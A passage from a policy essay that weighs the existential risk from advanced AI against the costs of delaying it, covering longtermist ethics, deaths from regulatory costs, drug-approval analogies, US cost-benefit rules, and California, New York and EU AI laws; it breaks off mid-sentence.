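Longtermists reply that the present danger may be temporary. In his 2014 talk, Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which is less stable than one on the launch pad or in space. Once people had settled many star systems, a single disaster would be unlikely to kill them all, and a safe superintelligence might prevent other catastrophes.

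This reply doesn't require confidence that the risk will fall. Even a 1% chance of a billion-year future amounts to an expected 10 million years, so raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would still be worth 100,000 years. Someone who rejects near-absolute priority on Thorstad's grounds has to be almost certain that the risk won't fall. But the reply makes policy depend on a small chance of a huge benefit, and there is no obvious point at which to stop applying the same reasoning. A one-in-a-million chance of a future a billion times larger would count for a thousand times as much as the original future.

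### Whether future people count

Near-absolute priority is much harder to defend on a person-affecting view. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life, on average, from each of the 6 billion people then alive. He considered this comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease, which would make existential risk a very important concern but not an overriding one.

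He added that some people now alive might live long enough to benefit from settling space, and that putting the chance below 1% would be overconfident. If so, survival matters much more to them, but so does speed, which his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence discusses.

On the person-affecting view, even a policy with bad permanent effects may harm no one in the distant future. A major policy changes which couples meet and when they conceive, so within a few generations the people alive are different from those who would otherwise have existed. The policy therefore typically makes no future person better or worse off. If a decision today led to a tyranny in 2200, it would harm none of the tyrant's subjects, provided their lives were worth living, because they would not otherwise have existed. Most people would still think the decision was bad, which suggests that the view leaves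 something out.

The total view implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of people who flourish, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Huemer discusses Parfit's suggestion that the best things in life have lexical priority, so that no amount of lesser pleasure could make up for the loss of Mozart's music. Risk is again a problem for this view. If any chance of producing a masterpiece takes priority over lesser goods, every charitable donation should go to training artists, and none to people whose lives are barely worth living.

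The stakes are also limited if the value of a future has a ceiling. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a future in which 100 billion people at a time live freely and happily. Few people would give up a guarantee of that future for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. A future near the ceiling might then be worth many times as much as the present, but not astronomically more.

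Suffering, however, doesn't seem to have a similar limit, since ten times as many people in torment seems about ten times as bad. If good things have a limit and suffering doesn't, a tiny chance of suffering on a cosmic scale could make humanity's survival bad on balance, and extinction would become something to aim for.

A regulator unsure which of these views is right can't average them, because the total view involves such large numbers that even a 1% chance that it is correct would dominate the result. Bostrom suggests imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. With a fifth of the seats, the total view's delegates could bargain for substantial protection for future generations, but they couldn't take over the whole budget. This approach fits democratic government better than giving survival near-absolute priority does, although it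 doesn't determine what the bargain should be.

### Surviving and flourishing

Even people who care mainly about the distant future may not want to maximize the chance of survival. *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that this goal, known as maxipok, overlooks ways to make a surviving future better. William MacAskill is a philosopher and a leading advocate of longtermism.

Forethought gives the example of a world in which terrorists could use biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian control would permanently make the future 5% less valuable. The effect of any policy x, compared with doing nothing, is

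$$(P_x-P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x-K_b)$$

where P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, K is the value of the future if humanity avoids it, and b stands for doing nothing. If the future without a world government is worth 100, the result is

$$0.01\times 100 + 1\times(95-100) = -4$$

Maxipok counts the gain of 1 from survival but not the loss of 5 in quality, so it favors the world government. Strict lexical priority for survival would also favor the world government, even if the loss were 50.

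The same trade-off applies to AI rules. If the delay rule made the future after survival about 0.1% worse forever, for instance by entrenching a few companies or an unaccountable agency, the loss would cancel its 0.1-point reduction in risk. But concern for the quality of the future can also favor delay. Forethought suggests that international agreements to slow AI could give people more time to think about which values and institutions to make permanent. It also proposes that major treaties lapse unless governments renew them, and that no single country or company dominate the institutions that govern AI.

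Bostrom defends maxipok by arguing that likely futures may fall into two groups, very good and very bad, with little in between. He thinks many reasonably good civilizations would gradually approach the best possible one. If they did, improving a future that was already good would achieve little compared with preventing a catastrophe.

Forethought replies that an immortal dictator might discover what is morally best and not care. People with different values might also divide up space, with some using their share well and others badly. This second possibility especially weakens Bostrom's defense because the future could then have any value between the two extremes, depending on how much each group controlled. It matters even if the best use of resources is a thousand times better than an ordinary one, which Forethought considers an open question.

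A better reply from Maxipok's defenders is that extinction, unlike most other changes, is sure to last. Suppose the world government's harm in the example has only a 10% chance of being permanent and would otherwise soon disappear. The expected loss then falls from 5 to 0.5, which is less than the gain of 1 from survival, so the world government is worth having. That remains true until the chance of permanence exceeds 20%.

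Forethought expects that advanced AI could make values, institutions and the distribution of power permanent within this century. That is possible, but no government has lasted even 10,000 years, so the case for it has to rest on arguments about what AI will be able to do. Bostrom had already accepted in 2014 that maxipok is at best a rule of thumb, and that small but lasting changes to the future are one of its exceptions. People still disagree about how often such changes happen and whether anyone can predict which will last.

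A regulator can reduce this problem by making restrictions temporary. If two rules lower existential risk by the same amount, a delay that ends on a fixed date is less likely to damage the future permanently than an authority that nobody can abolish.

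## What does restricting AI cost, and who pays?

Even a temporary restriction costs money that people would have spent on other things, including their own safety. Richer people tend to buy safer cars, live in healthier homes and see doctors sooner, so a rule that makes people poorer can cause some deaths while it prevents others. It can also delay inventions that would have saved lives. Critics of regulation therefore argue that caution also causes deaths, and that governments overlook them because nobody can identify the victims.

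### Deaths from lost income

In 1992 the White House budget office suspended its review of a workplace rule on air contaminants because its analysts thought the cost of the rule might cause more deaths than the rule would prevent. *Death by Regulation* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2017) defends this kind of analysis and reviews attempts to calculate how much spending leads to one death.

The direct method compares the death rates of people with different incomes. *Estimating Fatalities Induced by the Economic Costs of Regulations* (Keeney, 1997) estimates one death per $5 million of regulatory cost if everyone pays the same amount, or per $11.5 million if people pay in proportion to income. According to Broughel and Viscusi, direct estimates for the United States range from $8 million to $26 million per death in 2015 dollars. At $8 million per death, the delay rule's $289 billion cost would cause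 about 36,000 deaths.

The direct method probably overestimates the number of deaths, because illness also makes people poorer, and education may improve both income and health. Broughel and Viscusi cite a reanalysis of one cross-country comparison in which additional controls reduced the estimated effect of income to a tenth of its original size. Studies of sudden windfalls give mixed results. Deaths fell by 2% in US counties four or more years after a Native American casino opened, but one study of Swedish lottery winners found no effect of wealth on adult mortality.

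Viscusi (1994), in *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria*, avoids these correlations by dividing the value of a statistical life by the share of each extra dollar that people spend on health. Suppose people will pay $10 million to prevent one death, and ten cents of every dollar they lose would have gone to health. It then takes a loss of

$$\frac{\$10\text{ million}}{0.10}=\$100\text{ million}$$

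to remove $10 million of health spending and cause one death. Broughel and Viscusi (2021), in *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures*, put the figure at $83 million to $134 million, with a midpoint of $108.5 million. If much of the health care people buy does little to extend their lives, the true figure is higher.

At the midpoint, the delay rule would cause about 2,700 deaths through lost income, compared with the 340,000 it is assumed to prevent. It would save lives on balance if it lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 128,000, but it would have to lower the risk by 1 in 12,000 to pass a cost-benefit test. A rule that passes the cost-benefit test would therefore also save lives on balance, unless the low direct estimates are right. Adding the 2,700 deaths to the $850 cost would count some of the loss twice, because the $850 already includes money people would have spent on health care.

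Delayed medicine could matter far more than lost income. About 3.1 million Americans die each year. If treatments that would have prevented 1% of those deaths were delayed by a year, 31,000 more people would die. The treatments would have to prevent about 11% of all deaths to cancel out the 340,000 lives.

### Japan's reactors

A well-known recent example of caution causing deaths comes from Japan, which shut down its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima Daiichi accident in 2011 and replaced their output with fossil fuels. Electricity prices rose, by different amounts in different regions. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi used these differences in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* to estimate the effect of more expensive heating. People used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimate at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities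 with 28% of the population, which would be about 4,600 nationwide if the rest of the country was similar.

The deaths from the shutdown should be compared with those from accidents that might have happened if the other reactors had kept running. Neidell and colleagues instead compare them with the toll of the accident itself, which they put at 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation, but the shutdown came too late to prevent that accident. To justify 4,600 deaths, it would have had to remove, for example, a 1% chance of an accident that killed 460,000 people. On mainstream estimates, no reactor accident has killed close to that many, so the shutdown still looks like a mistake.

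Japan's reactor shutdown isn't much like the delay rule, however. The shutdown took away cheap power that people already used to keep warm, whereas the delay rule leaves existing AI systems in service. A closer equivalent would be a law that switched off models hospitals already relied on. The worst case is also very different, since a reactor accident can't kill everyone.

### Drugs that arrive late

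Drug approval is a better comparison, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds back new products until companies have tested them. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman studied a 1962 law that made companies prove their drugs worked. According to *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, a polemic against slow ethics reviews, he found that the law greatly slowed the arrival of new drugs without measurably improving safety.

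From 1992 the FDA charged companies fees and used the money to review drugs faster. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that the gains from faster review were equivalent to 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that the harm from drugs later withdrawn was no more than about 56,000 years.

That upper limit was probably far too low, because it relied on harms that patients, doctors and companies chose to report. For Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck withdrew in 2004, such reports implied 1,349 deaths. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused at least 88,000 serious heart attacks. If 44% were fatal and each death took 16 years of life, the loss was more than 600,000 years, about twice the highest estimate of the years gained from faster reviews. Another FDA official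 disputed Graham's numbers, and the FDA might have approved Vioxx even after a slower review. But the harm from a single rare mistake can plausibly outweigh the benefits of years of faster approvals, which is the main worry about releasing AI too soon.

Estimates of the harm from delay also depend on which drugs researchers count. *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies* estimates that a median of 79,920 years of life would be saved worldwide for each year sooner a cancer drug became available. The calculation uses 27 trials in which the drug prolonged survival, but a regulator doesn't know in advance which drugs will do so.

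*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) examines 90 uses of cancer drugs, including failures. The FDA approved these uses early, based on evidence such as shrinking tumors, before trials had confirmed a benefit. About 179,000 patients in Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, received the drugs during this early period. Fewer than half received a drug that was shown to prolong survival. Together, the patients gained about 76,000 years of life at an additional cost to Medicare of $20.1 billion. Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of the gain.

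That comes to about $263,000 per year of life, close to Jones's value of $250,000. By that standard, early access roughly broke even for Medicare. It did better for society as a whole, since part of the $20.1 billion was profit for drug companies. The cost per year of life ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer.

The FDA gives priority to promising drugs. *Special FDA designations for drug development* reports that these drugs offered a median gain equivalent to about two months of healthy life, compared with less than three days for drugs under standard review. If AI's medical benefits are similarly concentrated, a few well-chosen exemptions could avoid most of the harm from a delay. However, the prioritized drugs were also twice as likely to need label changes after approval, so the faster route was less safe.

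How much evidence a regulator should demand depends on whether it is worse to approve something bad or to block something good. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* cites a calculation that pancreatic cancer trials should allow a 24 to 28% chance of endorsing a useless drug, instead of the usual 2.5%, because dying patients lose little by trying one. The same reasoning supports a much stricter standard for an AI system that could cause extinction. Cancer patients can also consent to an experimental drug and bear most of the risk themselves, while releasing a dangerous AI system puts everyone at risk.

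An AI-designed drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years. If the trials are the bottleneck, delaying the AI by a year delays the cure by less than a year.

### Privacy rules and compliance costs

Technology companies often cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in 2018. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the law drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new ones. Jia, Jin and Wagman found that venture investment in European technology firms fell relative to investment in American ones. Both effects are substantial, but neither result includes the value of better privacy.

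The GDPR's effects are a poor guide to those of a rule for a few frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The GDPR applies to almost any business that handles personal data, and legal costs that are minor for a large company can put a two-person app maker out of business. A frontier rule would affect small firms mostly by delaying the better models they could build on.

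The EU's AI Act covers far more firms than the delay rule would. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into compliance, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, put the total at €31 billion over five years. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the Commission's cost study, objected that the think tank had applied the costs of high-risk systems much too widely and assumed that companies had no existing safeguards. These estimates predate the final law, which added duties for general-purpose models.

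Cost estimates for US state rules can also change substantially with the rules' scope. California's privacy agency first expected its rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits to cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. After narrowing the rules, it cut the estimate to about $1.2 billion. A review for the state's Chamber of Commerce argued that the original estimate was too low.

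For frontier developers, paperwork is a small part of the cost. If ten companies each spent $100 million a year on testing and reporting, the total would be $1 billion, or about $3 per American. Holding back a valuable product for a year could cost hundreds of times as much.

### What a year of waiting gives up

If AI would eventually raise output by some percentage, a one-year delay costs roughly that percentage of a year's GDP, before discounting. Suppose AI will raise output by 1% a year for ten years, with no further gains after that, and a rule postpones the whole process by one year. Output is then about 1% lower in each of the ten years than it would have been, for a total loss of about 10% of one year's GDP.

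| Eventual gain in output from AI | Cost of a one-year delay, per American | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66% | $560 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 7% | $5,950 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 100% | $85,000 | 1 in 120 |

The first row uses the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of the most that AI would add to productivity over ten years. The second uses a 2023 forecast by economists at Goldman Sachs, and the third is a hypothetical in which AI doubles output. A risk reduction of 1 in 1,000 would justify the delay in the first two cases but not in the third. Critics are right that $850 may be far too low, but a higher figure changes the result only if AI transforms the economy on a very large scale. People who expect AI to be that powerful often have reason to think it is more dangerous as well.

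The gains measured so far are much narrower than these forecasts. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15%, with the largest gains for beginners. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29% more cancers and reduced scan-reading work by 44%.

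But those gains came from systems that the delay rule would not affect. The support workers used an early language model, and the screening system was specialized. The cost of the delay is the additional benefit of the next generation of models, which nobody can measure before release.

Investors' losses are easier to estimate. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over the next five years. If $7 trillion of equipment stood idle for a year, investors who expected an 8% return would lose $560 billion, almost twice the assumed cost of the delay rule. Their losses under the delay rule would be smaller because companies could still use most of the equipment to run existing models.

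### Several catastrophes at once

A government that pays to reduce the risk from AI also has to consider pandemics, nuclear terrorism and other dangers. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) proves that preventing all of them can be a mistake, even if preventing each one would pass a cost-benefit test on its own.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are each certain to halve consumption later unless society prevents them. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption both now and later. With γ equal to 2, welfare is minus the sum of 1/c over the two periods, where c is consumption, so a number closer to zero is better.

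| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Preventing either of two catastrophes would cost 35% of consumption. People would give up as much as 40% to prevent one while still expecting the other, so each measure is worth its cost on its own. But paying for the first would leave them poorer, so losing each further dollar would hurt more. They would then give up only 33% of their remaining consumption to prevent the second, which is less than it costs.

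Choosing the best single measure first and then considering the rest can also lead to the wrong policy. In another example, one measure costs a third of consumption and is worth half, while two others each cost a fifth and are worth three-eighths. The first is the best single measure, but the best policy is to adopt only the other two. Similarly, an indefinite worldwide halt to AI could be the best single measure and still not belong in the best policy, if cheaper protections against AI and other dangers were available.

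Martin and Pindyck also try rough numbers for seven real threats, which don't include AI. At γ = 2, society should prevent all of them except earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. At γ = 4, it should also prevent the climate catastrophe, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes.

The delay rule costs 1% of GDP for one year, which is small enough for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. It would be somewhat harder to justify if the country had already adopted the five protections, which would permanently cost about 11% of consumption. At γ = 2, the lower consumption would raise the break-even risk reduction by about 30%, to roughly 1 in 9,000, ignoring any income that the protections preserve. The assumed reduction of 1 in 1,000 would still be well above that threshold.

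The possibility of extinction also changes how other catastrophes affect the value of preventing an AI disaster. In the main model, the prospect of other catastrophes that reduce income makes people willing to pay more to prevent any one of them, because they expect to be poorer and each dollar saved is worth more to them. A catastrophe that would kill everyone has the opposite effect, since people saved from AI might die anyway. Many real dangers both reduce income and kill people. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2019), a later paper that includes deaths, finds that avoiding major pandemics is worth at least 10% of annual consumption, partly because of the separate risk of economic contractions. The risk of pandemics likewise makes people willing to pay significantly more to reduce the risk to their consumption.

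### Who loses from delay

The effect of an average cost of $850 depends on who pays it. If everyone paid $850, someone earning $20,000 would lose more than 4% of their income, while someone earning $200,000 would lose less than half a percent. Keeney's estimates imply that equal payments cause more than twice as many deaths as payments in proportion to income. If the delay mainly reduced AI companies' profits, their shareholders would bear most of the cost and the effect on mortality would probably be smaller still.

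Restricting AI would give workers whose jobs it would replace longer to retrain or retire, and companies that sell older products would face less competition. Customers would lose the benefits of better AI, and so would workers it would have made more productive.

The sick would lose the most. The government couldn't compensate those who died waiting, but it could help other patients by funding clinical trials and other medical research. A tenth of what the delay costs would be about $29 billion, or about 60% of the annual budget of the National Institutes of Health. Spending that much might well speed up more treatments than the delay held back.

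People in other countries would also wait longer for American AI. They have no vote on whether it is delayed or released, although an extinction would kill them too. Poorer people may reasonably accept more risk for higher incomes, but that doesn't entitle the owners of an AI company to accept that risk for them.

### Cheaper protections

Narrow rules, such as compulsory isolation of test systems, can avoid many of these losses. But a government shouldn't reject the delay just because another measure provides more safety per dollar. Suppose the delay alone would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points, and better testing would remove 0.02 of those points for $15 a person. Testing would provide more safety per dollar, but a delay that removed the other 0.08 points would still be worth $8,000 a person. If testing removed 0.095 points, removing the remaining 0.005 would be worth only $500 a person,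 and the government should drop the delay.

Mills reports that President Trump and others who oppose a slowdown point to civil or criminal liability for companies that fail to make their products safe. Since no company could pay for the largest disasters, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes making companies pay punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes.

For example, the deaths of 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion at $10 million each. If one in a million escapes by an AI agent would lead to extinction, each escape carries an expected loss of

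$$\frac{\$3.4\times10^{15}}{1{,}000{,}000}=\$3.4\text{ billion}$$

A large AI company could pay that, and would have a strong reason to prevent the next escape. But nobody knows whether the right probability is one in a million or one in a billion, and the damages change in proportion. The method also fails if the first serious accident is the fatal one.

Compulsory insurance would ensure that companies could pay for ordinary accidents, and an insurer might inspect their safety measures before setting a price. But insurers cap their payouts. If a policy covers $10 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident does $10 billion of damage or kills everyone, so the price won't reflect the danger of extinction. Insurance and liability are better suited to fraud, faulty medical advice and contained cyberattacks, where they could replace much of the advance approval that a broad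 rule would require. For harms that could exceed any company's assets, the government would still need rules that apply beforehand.

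## How do governments weigh safety against growth?

US federal agencies ordinarily have to compare the benefits and costs of a costly rule, on AI or anything else, before adopting it. President Clinton imposed this requirement in 1993 through Executive Order 12866, and the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews the results. *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025) confirms that the 1993 order remains in force and that agencies may issue a rule only if its "benefits justify costs". The requirement doesn't apply to legislation or to companies' voluntary promises, which account for most of the important decisions about advanced AI so far.

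### What US agencies have to calculate

Circular A-4, a budget office document first issued in 2003, sets out the method. An agency identifies the market failure it wants to correct, compares several possible rules, and estimates the monetary value of as many of their effects as it can. It then discounts future effects at 3% and at 7% a year.

In November 2023 the Biden administration revised Circular A-4 for the first time in 20 years, according to Febrizio, Hay and Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The new version lowered the main discount rate to 2% and made it easier for agencies to count effects on foreigners and to give extra weight to poorer people. In January 2025 Trump ordered the budget office, in *Executive Order 14192*, to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text.

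The change in discount rate matters most for harms far in the future. If a life is worth $10 million, preventing a death 100 years from now is worth about $1.4 million today at 2%, $520,000 at 3% and $12,000 at 7%. The change matters much less for the delay rule. If the safety benefit arrives after ten years, it is worth about $8,200 a person at 2% and $5,100 at 7%, and the cost is $850 at either rate.

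Economists disagreed about the revision. Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA, told E&E News that revoking it was right (*Trump's 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp*). Cordes (2026), who reviewed the 2023 draft for the budget office, takes a middle position in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*. He thought the draft's proposed discount rate of 1.7% was falsely precise and suggested about 3%, with 2% and 4 or 5% as alternatives.

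Under the 2003 text, agencies focus on US citizens and residents and report effects on other countries separately. For an extinction risk, that focus leaves out nearly everyone affected. The delay rule is worth $3.4 trillion to Americans, but at the same value per life it would be worth about $77 trillion to people in other countries. Cordes would value foreign benefits at what Americans would pay for them. If Americans would pay 1% as much to protect a foreigner as to protect themselves, foreign benefits would add about $770 billion to the rule's value.

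### Harms that are hard to quantify

Under Circular A-4, an agency that can't put a value on an important benefit can calculate how large the benefit would have to be for the rule to break even. The Department of Homeland Security has done this for counterterrorism rules, because nobody can say how many attacks a border check will prevent. The break-even figure of 1 in 12,000 for the delay rule comes from the same kind of calculation, so existing guidance allows an agency to argue for the rule without a precise probability of disaster.

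Agencies have seldom used that freedom for the largest risks. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, found no public regulatory assessment that tried to value protection from misaligned AI, bioterrorism or pandemics. He noted that the Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero. He proposed amending the circular so that agencies would estimate such risks in numbers and also defend the policy in words, since multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can easily give a wrong answer. He also proposed that each relevant agency send the White House an annual plan for catastrophic and existential risks.

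LawAI, a legal research group, similarly asked the budget office in 2023 to treat existential threats as "important" effects even when they are very unlikely. This would stop agencies from ignoring the danger, but it could also let any agency justify a rule it already wanted by claiming a small effect on extinction risk. Phillips-Robins's demand for a written explanation is some protection against that.

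Circular A-4 also recognizes option value, but as a reason to delay a rule rather than a technology. It says agencies should count the value of waiting for better information as a cost of regulating immediately, and weigh it against the harm that occurs while they wait.

The 2022 act in which Congress defined existential risk also required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years (RAND, 2024), though an assessment doesn't oblige anyone to act on it.

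### A limit on costs alone

The order that restored the old circular also made the test harder to pass. For each new regulation, an agency must identify at least ten to repeal, and savings from deregulation must offset the new rule's full cost. An agency that adopted the delay rule would need to find $289 billion of savings elsewhere, and the rule's $3.4 trillion benefit wouldn't count toward the offset.

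A limit like this pushes agencies to remove old rules that no longer work, which they rarely do otherwise. But it can also block a new rule whose benefits are many times its costs. In practice, the ratio among significant rules has been below ten to one. *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026), from CEI, a group that favors deregulation, counted 59 deregulatory actions and 28 regulatory ones. Agencies can make up the difference with smaller repeals.

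An AI safety rule might avoid the limit, because the order exempts national security rules and lets the budget director exempt others. But Clark interprets the security exemption narrowly. The agency has to show in its analysis that security is the rule's main direct benefit, and for a binding regulation, OIRA must also agree that there is good cause to skip the usual public comment. A rule against AI-assisted attacks on power stations could plausibly qualify during an emergency, but a slower program to prevent accidents with advanced AI would have more trouble.

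### Why laws and promises escape the test

Congress can pass a law without showing that its benefits justify its costs. The Congressional Budget Office estimates what a bill would cost the government, and often what it would cost businesses, but it doesn't normally compare these costs with the value of lives saved. Congress could therefore enact or forbid the delay rule without estimating the risk of extinction.

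Congress can also stop an agency from considering cost. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act doesn't let the EPA consider cost when it sets national air quality standards. The standards must protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. This is close to putting health ahead of money, although the EPA doesn't have to eliminate every risk. No US law gives an agency similar instructions for advanced AI.

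The government doesn't have to calculate the effect of a voluntary accord, because the accord isn't a regulation and no one can enforce it. This makes an accord quick to arrange, but officials never have to say how much safety they expect from it.

### Federal policy on AI

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their safety tests to the government if they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The threshold was lower for models trained mainly on biological data. The order relied on the Defense Production Act and didn't restrict the release of models. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three days later he made it federal policy to preserve American dominance in AI in order to promote human flourishing, competitiveness and national security.

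President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed removing regulations that slow AI and directing federal money away from states with burdensome AI laws. It also addressed some catastrophic risks by supporting research on controlling AI systems and government tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. But it doesn't estimate how much growth or danger faster development would add, so readers can't tell whether it strikes a good balance.

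The administration has also tried to restrain the states. Congress rejected a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules in 2025. In December of that year, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. He argued that fifty different sets of rules would burden companies, especially start-ups. He wanted Congress to replace state laws, except those on child safety, with a national framework. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the outcome depends on the courts and Congress.

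*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the reports of 18 state AI committees and found that they emphasized benefits more than risks and discussed the risks only briefly. The dispute over regulation only partly follows party lines. The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) reports that the Republican governors of Florida and Utah were pursuing their own AI rules while Trump dismissed AI researchers' warnings as a "HOAX". Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, which would come closer to prioritizing survival than any policy the federal government has adopted.

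On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Outside audits could reveal dangers that a company has missed or ignored, but nobody can sue a company for breaking the accord, and it doesn't apply to developers that didn't sign.

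### California, New York and the European Union

State and European laws impose more definite duties. The table also includes the accord and SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

| Measure | Trigger | Main duty | Main exemption | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in training costs | Be able to shut the model down, and don't release it at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Smaller models | Vetoed for regulating by size instead of actual danger |
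| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Smaller developers | Protect the public while the industry grows |
| New York RAISE Act (in force from 2027) | Much the same as SB 53 | Publish a safety plan and report incidents within 72 hours | Universities doing research | Match California while Washington lags behind |
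| EU AI Act, most capable general models | Presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents | Military and national security uses | Protect health, safety and rights, and support a single market |
| White House accord (2026) | A company's signature | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Anyone who hasn't signed | Let companies police themselves |

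SB 1047 was the only one of these measures that would have made a model's release depend on a general standard of risk. In his veto message, Newsom objected that small, specialized models might be just as dangerous as large ones, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. He also worried that it would hold back innovation. The first objection is true, but a rule that misses some dangerous models can still be better than no rule if it makes the others safer. Newsom agreed that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

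A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. It would let a developer release a model even if the developer's framework accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe, as long as the developer described its methods honestly and followed them. The developer might still be liable under other laws. Disclosure costs far less than delay, and public criticism may make companies more careful, but disclosure is unlikely to be enough if companies take risks because of competition.

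New York's law followed a similar path. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's.

These laws specify how large a disaster must be to count. SB 53 covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's original bill used 100 people or $1 billion, which works out to $10 million per death if all 100 people die. But legislators set no limit on the probability of such a disaster, leaving open whether a 1 in 100 chance is acceptable, or 1 in a million. They also treated extinction like any other event above the threshold.

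The EU comes closer to setting a tolerable level of risk. Developers of "high-risk" systems, which include some used for hiring and credit, have to reduce the remaining risk until it is "acceptable", but the law doesn't define that with a number. Under a voluntary code of practice, developers of the most capable general models set their own criteria for accepting a risk, including the risk of losing control of the system.

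The EU has since made concessions to business, but mainly on rules about ordinary harms. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems will now begin in December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission wanted to lower costs and allow time to finish the technical standards that companies would follow. The delay doesn't cover the duties for the most capable general models, which have applied since August 2025.

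As of early October 2026, these governments had mostly required developers to examine the existential risk from AI and report what they found. None had put a price on that risk, set a maximum probability for it or given survival priority over growth.

### Risk targets in other industries

Regulators of other dangerous technologies set numerical limits. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death, an added risk of about 5 in 10 million a year. In aviation, any single failure that would destroy an airliner must have a probability of about 1 in a billion or less per flight hour.

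The UK's Health and Safety Executive combines a limit on risk with a cost test. It generally considers a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year intolerable for members of the public, whatever the benefits. Between that level and about 1 in a million, a company has to keep reducing the risk until further safety would cost grossly more than it is worth.

The forecasts of extinction from AI look high by these standards. In the 2022 tournament the median AI expert gave a 3% chance by 2100. Spread evenly over 78 years, this is an annual risk of

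$$1-(1-0.03)^{1/78}\approx 0.039\%$$

or about 1 in 2,600, nearly four times the British limit. The median superforecaster's 0.38% comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year. This is below the British limit, and less than half of an average American's risk of dying on the road, but it is still about 100 times the nuclear goal.

These comparisons treat extinction as many separate deaths. Regulators are usually stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. The British guideline is that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site should happen less than once in 5,000 years. If the allowed frequency fell in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that killed 8 billion people would have to be rarer than once in 800 billion years. No developer could demonstrate that, so applying the guideline this way would amount to a ban.

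A numerical target is useful only if engineers can estimate whether a design meets it. They can't test an airliner for a billion hours, but they can test its parts. If two independent controls each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

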